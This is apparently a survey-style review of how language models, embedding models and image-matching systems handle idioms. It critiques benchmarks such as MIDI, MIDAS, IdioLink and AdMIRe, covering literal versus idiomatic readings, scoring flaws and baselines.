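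Other recent studies use reasoning models on idioms without isolating the effect of reasoning. In *ITUNLP at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2*, Site, Arslan and Eryiğit (2026) prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.1 as a backup, to label a marked phrase as literal or idiomatic and then rank five images by how well they showed that meaning. Their system won a competition covering 15 languages, putting the right image first 60.1% of the time. The competition scored only the rankings, so the result does not show how often the labels were right.

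The ability to reason also does not guarantee that a model will prefer an idiom's figurative meaning. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) asked ten LLMs that can reason to score translations of English idioms into nine languages. Only Gemma-4-31B consistently scored idiomatic translations above word-for-word ones, such as a Spanish translation of "hit the sack" that means physically striking a sack.

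In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, the distilled Llama 70B did clearly worse than the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, choosing the right meaning of an idiom in context 44.0% of the time compared with 63.6%. The test covers 18 languages and dialects, none of them English, and R1's reasoning may have been poor training for many of them. Even when the prompt gave the idiom's meaning in English, the distilled model reached only 54.7%, while the ordinary one reached 85.2%. Such a low score on an easy question suggests a problem with the languages or the answer format rather than with reasoning about idioms. The testing software can also score the answer options by their probabilities without letting the model write anything first. If the researchers ran the distilled model that way, it could not reason before answering.

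## MIDI: literal readings in 18 languages and dialects

Almheiri and colleagues (July 2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, introduced MIDI, the test on which the distilled Llama 70B did so badly. MIDI provides the strongest evidence so far that fairly recent LLMs misread literal uses. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 chose the right meaning for 97.0% of idiomatic uses but only 35.2% of literal ones. Native speakers did much better on a sample of the questions, so bad items don't explain the whole gap, though the wording of the question may explain part of it.

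### Fish or crab

Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in common use, about 100 for most languages and 300 for Chinese. The researchers grouped the languages by how much digital text and support each has. Chinese, Japanese and Russian are high-resource, while Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic are medium-resource. The other twelve, including Yoruba, Tamil, Kazakh, and Egyptian, Moroccan and Syrian Arabic, are low-resource.

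Every idiom appears idiomatically in one sentence and one short dialogue. Of these idioms, 1,911 also appear literally in a sentence and a dialogue, for a total of 8,378 contexts. For example, the Javanese *mangan ati*, literally "to eat liver", means feeling hurt in one context and eating liver in another. Native speakers wrote the sentences, so they are unlikely to be in models' training data. GPT-5 drafted the dialogues and answer options, and native speakers revised them. The drafts in Yoruba, Minangkabau and UAE Arabic were so poor that the revisers rewrote almost everything.

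The model reads a sentence or dialogue and then answers the question "What does the phrase mean?" by choosing one of four options. The Yoruba *eja n bakan?* literally asks "fish or crab?" and idiomatically asks whether something turned out well or badly. In its literal version, the sentence asks whether someone wants fish or crab with their food, and in the dialogue a man called Baba Lagbaja is asked the same kind of question. In English, the options are roughly:

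- A: whether they will eat the food with fish or crab
- B: whether Baba Lagbaja likes crab or fish
- C: someone is asking whether you used fish or crab
- D: whether the matter they discussed went well or not

The answer here is A, but it would be D if the phrase were used idiomatically. Items usually have a correct literal meaning, a correct idiomatic meaning, and one wrong option of each kind, though this one has three literal options.

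Random guessing scores 25%. A model that always chose the idiomatic meaning would score 54% overall while getting every literal use wrong.

### Scores by reading

The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the nine models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | High: idiomatic | High: literal | Medium: idiomatic | Medium: literal | Low: idiomatic | Low: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
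| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 35.2 | 97.2 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 40.2 | 99.2 | 72.1 | 94.8 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.9 | 43.8 | 96.2 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 42.3 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 70.7 | 45.2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4 | 67.0 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 49.0 | 29.3 | 33.5 | 43.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.3 | 25.7 | 36.3 | 32.8 | 27.1 | 28.9 |

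On idiomatic uses, the top three models do worst in the low-resource languages, as one would expect if they know fewer idioms in those languages. Their literal scores, however, are lowest in the high-resource languages.

Almheiri and colleagues were surprised that the medium-resource languages had the highest overall scores. They suggest this may be because the training text is cleaner and because these languages have fewer literal items (Vietnamese has none). The mix of items explains only a little of GPT-5.2's lead in these languages, which would shrink from about 24 points to 21 if both groups had the same mix. Nearly all of the lead comes from the model's higher accuracy on literal uses in UAE Arabic and Indonesian.

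Some of the main results for smaller models are clearly too low. The same paper reports scores for unmodified Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B as a baseline for an experiment that changes their internal activations. On high-resource sentences, Qwen's baseline score was 61.9%, against 30.6% in the main results. On medium-resource sentences, Llama's was 78.6%, against 27.6%. The largest difference is on medium-resource dialogues when the prompt also supplied the idiom's meaning, where Qwen's two scores were 98.0% and 35.0%.

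The prompt format or the way the software read the answers is the more likely cause of the differences of more than 30 points between the two experiments. Their different ways of averaging over languages cannot produce gaps that large. The ranking of the open models therefore means little, and the researchers' suggestion that small or sparsely activated models struggle with idioms in many languages has little support. GPT-5.2, Gemini and Gemma can't have had much trouble with the format, since they answered at least 96% of the high-resource idiomatic questions correctly.

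### Native speakers on the same questions

Native speakers of nine of the languages averaged 94% on the questions for a random 10% of the idioms. The best proprietary model for each language averaged 81% on the same questions, and the best open model averaged 72%.

Splitting the scores by reading shows where the difference lies. The table compares people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percent.

| Language | Idiomatic: people | Idiomatic: Gemini | Literal: people | Literal: Gemini |
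|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 95 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Russian | 100 | 100 | 98 | 30 |
| Arabic (UAE) | 95 | 95 | 100 | 72 |
| Indonesian | 90 | 95 | 92 | 75 |
| Vietnamese | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Arabic (Egypt) | 100 | 100 | 82 | 65 |
| Arabic (Morocco) | 95 | 95 | 83 | 28 |
| Minangkabau | 100 | 79 | 88 | 88 |
| Yoruba | 100 | 95 | 86 | 71 |
| Average | 97 | 95 | 89 | 59 |

Gemini matched or beat people on idiomatic uses in seven of the nine languages. On literal uses it trailed them by 30 points on average, and by 68 in Russian.

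The samples are small. The percentages suggest that the literal scores are based on about seven questions in Yoruba and eight in Minangkabau, compared with about 40 in Russian. The human test did not include Chinese, which supplies almost half of the literal items in the high-resource group. The human scores support the low Russian result well, but they don't show how many of the Chinese literal items people would get right.

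### Measuring idiomatic bias

To find out which reading a model prefers by default, Almheiri and colleagues removed the context. They asked what each phrase means and offered only its idiomatic and literal meanings, both of which are correct. The bias score is the difference between the two shares:

$$\Delta = \%\ \text{idiomatic} - \%\ \text{literal}$$

Gemini chose the idiomatic meaning 89.7% of the time and the literal one 10.3%, so its score is +79.4. Gemma scored +57.4, GPT-5.2 +54.9 and Mixtral −2.1. Mixtral had the highest accuracy on literal uses, at 64.4% across all languages, compared with 50.8% to 53.2% for the other three. The researchers conclude that a strong idiomatic bias makes a model worse at recognising literal uses.

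That may be true, but the comparison between models gives it little support. Across all nine models, the correlation between bias and literal accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is about +0.19. Without Mixtral it is about +0.62, so among the other eight, models with more bias tended to do better on literal uses. This is probably because weak models do badly on everything and, when they guess, show little preference for either meaning. The faulty scores of some open models make the correlation even harder to interpret.

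In the medium- and low-resource languages, Mixtral did better on literal uses than on idiomatic ones. This may be because it failed to recognize many of the idioms and defaulted to the literal meanings of their words.

A comparison within one model would be more informative. If bias causes the errors, Gemini should misread literal uses more often for phrases whose idiomatic meaning it chooses when given no context. It would also help to count how often its wrong answers to literal items were the phrase's correct idiomatic meaning rather than another wrong option.

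A preference for the idiomatic meaning does harm only if it persists when the context calls for the literal one, so a high bias score is not a fault in itself. Someone who asks what "kick the bucket" means, without giving a sentence, almost certainly wants to know about the idiom.

### Memory and reasoning

MIDI has two more tests, meant to separate memorization from reasoning. In the memory test, the model gets the idiom without context and must choose its figurative meaning from the four options. Gemini scored 95.0%, GPT-5.2 89.3% and Gemma 78.9%. In the low-resource languages, Gemini fell only to 92.5%, but Gemma fell to 67.3%.

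In the reasoning test, the prompt gives an idiomatic context and the idiom's meaning in English. Gemini scored 98.0%, GPT-5.2 96.4% and Gemma 93.9%. The test requires little reasoning, because the model only has to match an English definition to an option in another language. Even so, it was too hard for small models in some languages. In the activation experiment, Qwen3 4B found the right option for 99% of the Syrian Arabic dialogues but only 14% of the Yoruba ones, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 99% and 34%. Their trouble with Yoruba idioms therefore seems to start with a poor grasp of the language in general.

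Both tests cover only idiomatic meanings, a limitation that Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that the strong models know most of the idioms, so missing knowledge is unlikely to cause the literal errors. A more relevant test would state the idiomatic meaning and then present a literal context, in which the model has to set that meaning aside.

Almheiri and colleagues also tried to shift two small models between memory and reasoning by steering their activations, the vectors that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. At a given layer, they averaged these vectors over prompts that call for reasoning and over prompts that call for memory, and took the difference:

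$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

They then added a small multiple of $r$ to the model's activation $h$ while it answered:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r, \qquad |\alpha| = 0.1$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards memory. Average gains were between 0.36 and 0.78 percentage points, and were largest in the low-resource languages. Directions from MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, worked about as well as directions from MIDI.

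Pushing towards memory and pushing towards reasoning both helped, with memory slightly ahead. The researchers take this as a sign that the two abilities are intertwined, with memory supplying the possible meanings and reasoning choosing between them. The gains could also be due to chance. The researchers tried 15 layers in Llama and 17 in Qwen and kept the best layer for each language, task and direction. In a language with 200 questions, one more correct answer adds half a percentage point, so picking the best of many attempts could yield small gains in both directions even if steering did nothing useful. Steering along random directions of the same length, and choosing the best layer in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

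### How much of the literal gap is real

The wording of the question may favour idiomatic answers. People seldom ask what a phrase means when it is used literally, so "What does the phrase mean?" can sound like a request for the dictionary meaning of an idiom. The prompt includes an instruction to choose the most appropriate option based on the context, but the question doesn't mention the context. GPT-5's instructions for drafting the items contained a clearer question, which began with whether the meaning was figurative or literal. Rerunning the test with that question would take little effort and would show how many of the errors come from the wording.

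Results on DICE give some reason to expect an improvement. In that test, models directly label each use as figurative or literal, and Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, labelled about 87% of the literal sentences correctly. This is only weak evidence, because DICE is in English and has different items. Still, it would be odd if GPT-5.2 could not tell from a Russian dialogue that the speakers were speaking literally.

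The question's wording can't be the only cause, because it was the same in every language and the literal scores still varied widely. In the human sample, Gemini got 72% of the literal uses right in UAE Arabic and 28% in Moroccan Arabic. Different native speakers wrote the items for each dialect, and some may have given clearer clues to the literal reading or written more natural literal options. Their ratings of how plausible each idiom's literal sense is could help test this. If the errors are concentrated in idioms with low ratings, the models may mostly be failing on contrived sentences.

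The revisers prepared the options for the dialogues, but the researchers also used them for the sentences, where they don't always fit. In the Yoruba item, one option names Baba Lagbaja, who doesn't appear in the sentence. Almheiri and colleagues say that the mismatch especially affects Japanese, where some idioms have several plausible literal meanings. The scores support this. Native speakers of Japanese answered every sampled dialogue question correctly but only 78% of the sentence questions, and Gemini's score dropped from 84% to 61%. The mismatch may also partly explain why scores in the main results were higher for dialogues than for sentences. The researchers attribute that difference to the additional clues in a conversation.

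Poorly matched options still explain little of the gap between literal and idiomatic readings. GPT-5.2 scored 67.1% on dialogues in the high-resource languages, where the options fit, and about half of those dialogues are literal. Since its score on idiomatic uses was near-perfect, it must have answered at most about 40% of the literal dialogue questions correctly.

The human scores are the best reason to take the gap seriously. People saw the same questions and options, and on average they answered 89% of the literal items correctly. Whatever reading the question invites, people usually understood that it was about the phrase in its context. GPT-5.2 and Gemini often answered as if it were not. That is a failure for anyone who wants to ask a model about a phrase in a text, but it doesn't prove that the models failed to notice the literal use.

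### MIDAS: knowing what idioms mean

The five-option questions that Kim and colleagues used to study memorisation come from MIDAS, a much larger dataset of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. The four wrong options are the meanings of other idioms. Two resemble the idiom's wording and two resemble its meaning. The literal meaning is never the right answer, so the questions don't penalise a model with a strong bias towards idiomatic readings.

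GPT-4o scored 91.1% in English, 91.4% in Chinese and 88.1% in German, but only 71% to 73% in Korean, Arabic and Turkish. A model had to answer each question correctly three times to get credit, which lowered the scores. Like the memory test in MIDI, these results show that even strong models know idioms better in some languages than in others.

MIDAS also shows how hard it is to measure memorisation. It counted an idiom as memorised if the model could supply the last word. By this test, Aya-Expanse-32B had memorised 80.4% of the English idioms and GPT-4o 67.2%, yet GPT-4o was better at choosing their meanings. The two rates are not really comparable, because Aya passed if the right word was among its five most probable continuations, while GPT-4o had five attempts to produce it. Those attempts used the same prompt at the lowest temperature, where a model mostly repeats itself, so Aya's test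 was probably easier.

Models also did better on idioms whose meanings can be guessed from the words. Each model rated how guessable each idiom was, from 1 to 5, after seeing its meaning. For GPT-4o, the English idioms it had answered correctly averaged 2.69 and the others 2.09. Kim and colleagues infer that models partly work out an idiom's meaning from its words. That fits the data, but a model may also rate an idiom as easier to guess because it already knows the meaning, as people tend to do.

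The test of step-by-step reasoning had a clearer result. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B, did better with its reasoning switched on than off in all six languages. With reasoning off, it did worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5. Telling Qwen2.5 to think step by step in the idiom's language helped in Korean and Turkish and hurt in the other four. This is evidence that trained reasoning can help a model recall or infer what an idiom means, but it isn't evidence about literal uses.

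### The opposite preference in Moroccan Arabic

A newer study, *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026), found that models leaned towards literal meanings when choosing between a literal and a figurative English translation of Moroccan Arabic expressions. The figurative translation is always the right answer. One expression literally means "there is dough in his belly" and describes someone evasive. The dataset has 423 standalone idioms, metaphors and proverbs, and 1,801 sentences containing figurative language.

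| Model | Expression, no examples | Sentence, no examples | Expression, six examples | Sentence, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 62.1% | 95.9% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 66.5% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.5% | 57.9% | 97.1% | 98.2% |

When given only the expression and no examples, the two Claude models chose the literal translation more often than the figurative one. In MIDI, Gemini and GPT-5.2 strongly preferred the idiomatic meaning without context. These results come from different models answering different questions, and a literal translation is a reasonable choice if nobody has said what the translation is for. A model's idiomatic bias is therefore better understood as a response to a particular question than as a fixed trait.

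The effect of the examples supports this. Six solved examples can't have taught Claude Sonnet the meanings of hundreds of other expressions, but they showed that the task called for the figurative translation. They also revealed a shortcut, since a model that always picks the less literal option would score 100%. The scores of 96% to 98% show that GPT-4.1 and Sonnet can tell figurative translations from literal ones, but they are little evidence of whether the models use context.

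Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, scoring only 50.36% on expressions. R'baiti and colleagues suggest that differences in training and capabilities may explain this, but a formatting problem is more likely. Three much weaker models got exactly the same score, which is about what a model would get by giving the same letter every time. When Opus had to write translations itself, with the same number of examples, it received the highest ratings of any model for conveying the meaning of the expressions.

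The literal preference is not only an effect of being given two options, since GPT-4.1 also produces overly literal translations on its own. Of the 100 translations the researchers examined, 57 were correct and 43 were overly literal. For a translator, being overly literal is the opposite of the error that MIDI measures, and the same system can make both.

### Newer models and parallel idioms

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are still the newest models with published scores for literal uses in many languages. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Moroccan study tested them only on figurative uses. *VIVID* (August 2026), a benchmark of Vietnamese idioms and proverbs, tests how well models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, explain what the expressions mean.

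*A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding* (Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) introduces XMPIE, a dataset that could make comparisons between languages fairer. MIDI has different idioms in each language, so a low score in Russian may reflect the language or the particular idioms. For XMPIE, 89 language experts started from the same English idioms and looked for equivalents in 34 languages and varieties. "Bad apple" becomes "rotten apple" in Turkish but "lousy sheep" in Ukrainian. For some of the expressions, they also made images of the idiomatic and literal meanings, with three distractors. Adding sentences that use each expression literally and idiomatically would let researchers test literal readings while keeping the idiomatic meaning the same across languages.

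## Whether embeddings place an idiom near its meaning

Researchers can also test a model without asking it questions, by measuring how close together its embeddings of different phrases are. Many search systems rely on this closeness. For example, someone who searches for a sentence containing an unfamiliar idiom may want other sentences with the same meaning, many of which won't contain the idiom.

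For such a search to work, the vector for "break the ice" should lie near "ease the tension" in a sentence about a dinner party and near "crack the frozen surface" in one about a harbour. A model that builds the vector mainly from "break" and "ice" will place it near "crack the frozen surface" in both sentences.

Embedding models have done poorly at placing idioms near their meanings in published tests. On *IdioLink*, a search benchmark by Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026), the best of 24 models scored 59.1% without extra training. A system that only matched the words of the phrase would score about 50%.

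### Swapping in synonyms

In *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models*, Garcia, Vieira and colleagues (2021) replaced each of 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds in two ways. For example, they replaced "grey matter" with "brain", a synonym of the whole compound, and with "silvery material", which combines synonyms of its parts. A model that represents the idiomatic meaning should place "grey matter" closer to "brain" than to "silvery material". They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

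All five models produced very similar vectors for a sentence with the compound and the same sentence with its synonym. This similarity may come from the rest of the sentence, since the two versions shared all their other words and the English sentences averaged 23 words. GloVe, which ignores context, did about as well. When Garcia and colleagues compared only the vectors of the compound and its synonym, the similarities varied much more and, for most models, tended to be lower for more idiomatic compounds.

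High similarities also mean little because the vectors of models like BERT tend to point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated phrases score as similar. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) extended the dataset to 32,200 sentences and rescaled the similarities so that the score for random phrases became the bottom of the scale. If random phrases already score 0.8, for instance, a score of 0.9 is only halfway up the new scale. He, Garcia and colleagues concluded that models still rely on superficial clues from the individual words.

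Training can move the vectors. He, Scarton and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Idiomatic Representation in Multiple Languages via an Adaptive Contrastive Triplet Loss*, used groups of three sentences. One mentions Babe Ruth's "home run" record, the second replaces the compound with a correct paraphrase, "baseball run", and the third with an incorrect one, "house run". Let $a$ be the vector of the first sentence, $p$ that of the correct paraphrase and $n$ that of the incorrect one. The training procedure minimises

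$$L = \max\big(0,\; sim(a, n) - sim(a, p) + m\big)$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.3. If the original has a similarity of 0.7 to the wrong paraphrase and 0.6 to the right one, the loss is 0.4. It falls to zero once the right paraphrase is ahead by at least 0.3. (The paper prints the two similarities with their signs reversed, which would push the idiom away from its correct paraphrase, so this is presumably a slip.)

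On the similarity task from SemEval-2022, this training raised the correlation for idiom pairs from 0.225 to 0.548, above the competition's best score of 0.428, but the correlation for ordinary sentence pairs fell from 0.838 to 0.716. The method also replaces each idiom with a single new token, so someone has to find the idioms in a text before the model can embed it.

### How IdioLink works

IdioLink tests embeddings in a search, where a model has to pick out the right texts from thousands. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues took 107 idioms from MAGPIE that are idiomatic in 25% to 75% of their occurrences there, so that both readings are in real use. For each idiom, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 100 documents of one or two sentences, spread evenly over ten topics such as politics, food and medicine. The documents come in four types. For "break the ice", they might read like this:

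- *Literal* (40 documents): The crew had to break the ice around the hull before the ship could sail.
- *Idiomatic* (20): The chef told a joke to break the ice with the new cooks.
- *Simplification* (20), a copy of an idiomatic document with the phrase explained: The chef told a joke to ease the tension with the new cooks.
- *Sense* (20), a separate text that expresses the same idea: A round of introductions helped the delegates relax with one another.

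Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote ten idiomatic and ten literal queries for each idiom. The full dataset has 10,700 documents and 2,140 queries. The test set covers 75 of the idioms, with 7,500 documents and 1,500 queries. The correct results for a literal query are the 40 literal documents for the same idiom, and those for an idiomatic query are the idiom's 60 documents of the other three types.

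Three annotators checked all 1,560 texts for 13 test idioms and made 125 corrections. For the other idioms, they reviewed only the texts that GPT-4o mini had flagged. GPT-4o mini had missed 42 faults in the 1,300 fully checked documents, so about 3% of the documents for the other idioms may still contain a fault.

An embedding model turns each document into a vector in advance, then turns the query into a vector and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to it. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues score the ranking with two measures. One is R-Precision, the share of correct documents among the top $R$ results, where $R$ is the total number of correct documents, here 40 or 60. If 30 of the top 60 results for an idiomatic query are correct, its R-Precision is 50%.

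The other measure, nDCG@10, covers only the first ten results and gives more weight to the higher ones. Let $rel_i$ be 1 if the result in position $i$ is correct and 0 if not. Then:

$$DCG@10 = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad nDCG@10 = \frac{DCG@10}{\text{best possible } DCG@10}$$

Three correct results score 47% in positions 1, 2 and 3, but only 25% in positions 3, 7 and 9. A model can reach 100% on this measure without finding any paraphrases, because the 20 idiomatic documents are enough to fill the first ten places. R-Precision is the better test of whether a model links an idiom to texts that don't contain it.

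### What a phrase matcher would score

Of the 100 documents for each idiom, 60 contain the phrase (40 literal and 20 idiomatic). Suppose that a system ranks these 60 first, in random order, and takes no notice of their meaning. For a literal query, two thirds of its top 40 results will be correct on average. For an idiomatic query, its top 60 results will be exactly those 60 documents, of which only the 20 idiomatic ones are correct. Since the two kinds of query are equally common, its average R-Precision is

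$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{40}{60} + \frac{20}{60}\right) = 50\%$$

The paper does not include this calculation, but an experiment in its appendix confirms the result. BM25, a standard search method that counts matching words, scored 49.2% when the query was the phrase alone. By the same reasoning, its nDCG@10 should be 50%, and it was 49.9%.

Other imaginary systems are also useful for comparison:

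| System | Literal queries | Idiomatic queries | Average R-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the phrase, ignores the reading | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Finds the phrase and all paraphrases, ignores the reading | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Finds the phrase, always gets the reading right, finds no paraphrases | 100% | 33% | 67% |

A score of about 50% can therefore come from a system that has learned nothing about meaning or from one that has learned every idiom but doesn't use the context. A system that told the readings apart perfectly would reach 67% without linking any idiom to a paraphrase, and no model in the study scored that high, even after fine-tuning. The averages alone can't show how well any of the models links idioms to paraphrases, but separate scores for literal and idiomatic queries, or for each type of document, would show this.

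### Instructions, spans and fine-tuning

Golan Hashiloni and colleagues tested each model in four ways, with and without an instruction and with two kinds of query vector.

The instruction names the phrase and directs the model to retrieve documents with the same conceptual meaning, based on whether the phrase is used literally or idiomatically. It doesn't specify which use applies.

The usual query vector is a *sentence embedding*, which represents the whole text. A *span embedding* represents only the marked phrase. The model first processes the complete sentence and produces a vector $h_i$ for each token. The span embedding is the average over the set $P$ of tokens that make up the phrase:

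$$v_{\text{span}} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} h_i$$

Each $h_i$ depends on the surrounding words, so the average can still reflect the context. The documents always keep their sentence embeddings, since a real search system would have no way to locate the relevant words in them.

The table shows R-Precision in percent for BM25 and seven of the models without fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Sentence | Span | Sentence, with instruction | Span, with instruction |
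|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructOR-xl | 1.5B | 23.6 | 56.0 | 31.8 | 59.1 |
| GritLM-7B | 7B | 13.9 | 32.8 | 49.5 | 57.4 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron | 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 54.2 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 7B | 34.6 | 37.6 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| DRAMA-1B | 1B | 19.7 | 52.0 | 23.9 | 50.3 |
| Contriever | 0.11B | 9.6 | 38.4 | 15.1 | 42.1 |
| BGE-multilingual-gemma2 | 9B | 37.5 | 12.7 | 38.9 | 28.5 |
| BM25 (word matching) | – | 36.0 | 49.2 | – | – |

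With ordinary sentence embeddings and no instruction, 23 of the 24 models did worse than BM25 with the same full sentences. This is probably because a sentence embedding mostly reflects the topic, so a query about breaking the ice at a political summit brings up documents about politics, most of which belong to other idioms.

On average, the instruction added 11 points, the span embedding 12, and the two together 22. Part of this gain probably comes from giving the phrase more weight rather than from capturing its meaning. The instruction repeats the phrase, and the span embedding leaves out the vectors of all the other words. BM25 does not represent meaning, but its R-Precision also rose by 13 points when the query was cut down to the phrase.

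Phrase matching can't be the whole explanation, though. Cutting the query down to the phrase lowered BM25's nDCG@10 from 59.1% to 49.9%, while span embeddings raised the models' nDCG@10 by 13 points on average. With both additions, Llama-Embed-Nemotron reached 78.5%. To rank the top ten results that well, it must have used context to tell many literal and idiomatic uses apart.

Even with both span embeddings and the instruction, only seven of the 24 models beat the 49.2% R-Precision that BM25 reached with the phrase alone. The researchers' statement that models using span embeddings consistently outperform BM25 therefore overstates the R-Precision results.

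Model size explains little, since InstructOR-xl beat models five times as large. How a model normally forms its vectors seems to matter more. InstructOR-xl and Contriever normally average over all tokens, and span embeddings raised their scores by about 30 points. Linq-Embed-Mistral and BGE-multilingual-gemma2 normally use the last token's vector instead. Span embeddings raised the first model's score by 3 points and lowered the second's by 25, perhaps because these models weren't trained to use averaged vectors.

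Fine-tuning helped too. The researchers trained five models on 440 queries covering 22 idioms, none of which appears in the test. Each query came with one correct document, two that use the same idiom in the other reading, and three about different idioms. E5-base has only 110 million parameters, and its score rose from 20.0% to 55.4% with sentence embeddings and from 30.2% to 58.6% with span embeddings. DRAMA-1B had the best score, 60.7%, up from 52.0%. Models generally did worse when trained with the instruction than without it.

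E5-base probably learned that the task requires giving more weight to the phrase and less to the topic, since it could hardly have learned the meanings of 75 test idioms from sentences about 22 others. Some of the information it needed must already have been in the model.

### Matching idioms to pictures

A picture can show a meaning without using any of the idiom's words. *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition called AdMIRe that uses pictures for this reason. A system reads a sentence with a phrase such as "bad apple" and ranks five images by how well they show what the phrase means there. Two images show the idiomatic meaning, one strongly and one mildly. Another two show the literal meaning, again one strongly and one mildly, and the fifth is unrelated. The organisers wrote the scene descriptions, generated the images with Midjourney,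 and left out idioms that are hard to draw, such as "kangaroo court".

The dataset has 100 English and 55 Portuguese expressions. The English test used only 15 of the English expressions, with one sentence each. An extended test used all 100, each in the reading that the main data had left out, so a system that had memorised an expression's reading from the training data would get it wrong. The main score is the share of sentences for which the system ranks the right image first.

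Some teams used CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a shared vector space, to rank the images by their similarity to the sentence. Others showed the images to a generative model. Vaiani, Napolitano and Cagliero (2025), in *PoliTo at SemEval-2025 Task 1*, tried both methods on the same English sentences. The table also includes the winning team and the people the organisers tested.

| System | Test (15 sentences) | Extended test (100 sentences) |
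|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step prompts with solved examples | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| PALI-NLP, the winner | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| People, average | – | 0.71 |
| People, combined rankings | – | 0.83 |

The extended test is the better guide. The main test had 13 sentences in Portuguese, and the winning team got all of them right but scored only 0.45 on the extended test.

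A system can identify the right meaning here and still be marked wrong, because it must rank the strong picture of that meaning above the mild one. A system that always identified the right meaning but couldn't tell the two pictures apart would score 0.50. Confusing the two pictures probably explains some of the human errors too, since people ranked images only for idioms they said they knew.

Most teams first used a language model to classify the phrase as idiomatic or literal and then ranked the images, and the two steps had opposite biases. Three teams found that their LLMs tended to label phrases idiomatic whatever the context. PALI-NLP reduced this bias by having the LLM write literal examples of the phrase before giving it the sentence, which raised the accuracy of its labels from 91.4% to 98.6%. The models that match text to images tended towards literal meanings instead. Pickard and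 colleagues suspect this is because these models are trained on image captions, which seldom contain idioms. AlexUNLP addressed the literal bias by replacing idiomatic phrases with plain ones before the matching, so that "dirty money" became "illegal money".

*MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round of the competition. The winning system, by Site and colleagues, ranked the right image first for 67% of literal sentences and 55% of idiomatic ones. It won partly because it covered all 15 languages, none of which was English. Another team averaged 66% on the 12 languages that both teams covered, compared with the winner's 60%, but it scored zero for the three languages it skipped.

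Systems that relied on embeddings had more trouble with idiomatic sentences than with literal ones. The system in *PolyFrame at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2* (2026) ranked images using pretrained encoders without further training. It scored 57% on literal sentences but only 16% on idiomatic ones, below the 20% expected from guessing. It also replaced idioms with plain synonyms, but only when a classifier labelled them idiomatic, and the classifier may have missed many of them.

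Arslan and colleagues leave the causes of the errors to future work. Training on image captions is a plausible reason that the systems using CLIP or a similar model do poorly on idiomatic sentences.

### Why a weak vector doesn't prove missing knowledge

Llama 2 13B's low score on idioms is weak evidence that it has a particular problem with them, because its vectors were poor at representing sentences in general. They reached a correlation of only 0.171 on the idiom pairs from SemEval-2022, which He and colleagues take as a surprising inability to represent idioms. But the same vectors reached only 0.486 on ordinary sentence pairs, where embedding models a fraction of Llama's size scored above 0.8.

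This is to be expected of generative models such as Llama, which are trained to predict the next token. This training does not require the meaning of a sentence to fit into one vector, or sentences with the same meaning to have similar vectors. The model's knowledge of an idiom may be spread over several tokens and layers, and averaging them would then mix it with information about topic and grammar.

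Another problem is that in a model like Llama, the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "She broke the ice with a joke", the vectors for "broke the ice" can't reflect the joke, because it comes later. The model can still use the joke when it answers a question about the sentence.

IdioLink scores depend heavily on how researchers extract a vector. GritLM-7B scored 13.9% with a plain sentence embedding and 57.4% with an instruction and a span embedding. Its weights were the same both times, so the information behind the higher score was already available to the model, and judging it by the first score alone would badly underestimate it.

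Gemini's lead over CLIP on the AdMIRe images supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because they are different models. A cleaner comparison would test whether one generative model can choose the right paraphrase for sentences where its own vectors favour the wrong one. Experiments that alter a model's hidden states and record how its answers change could also show which information the model uses.

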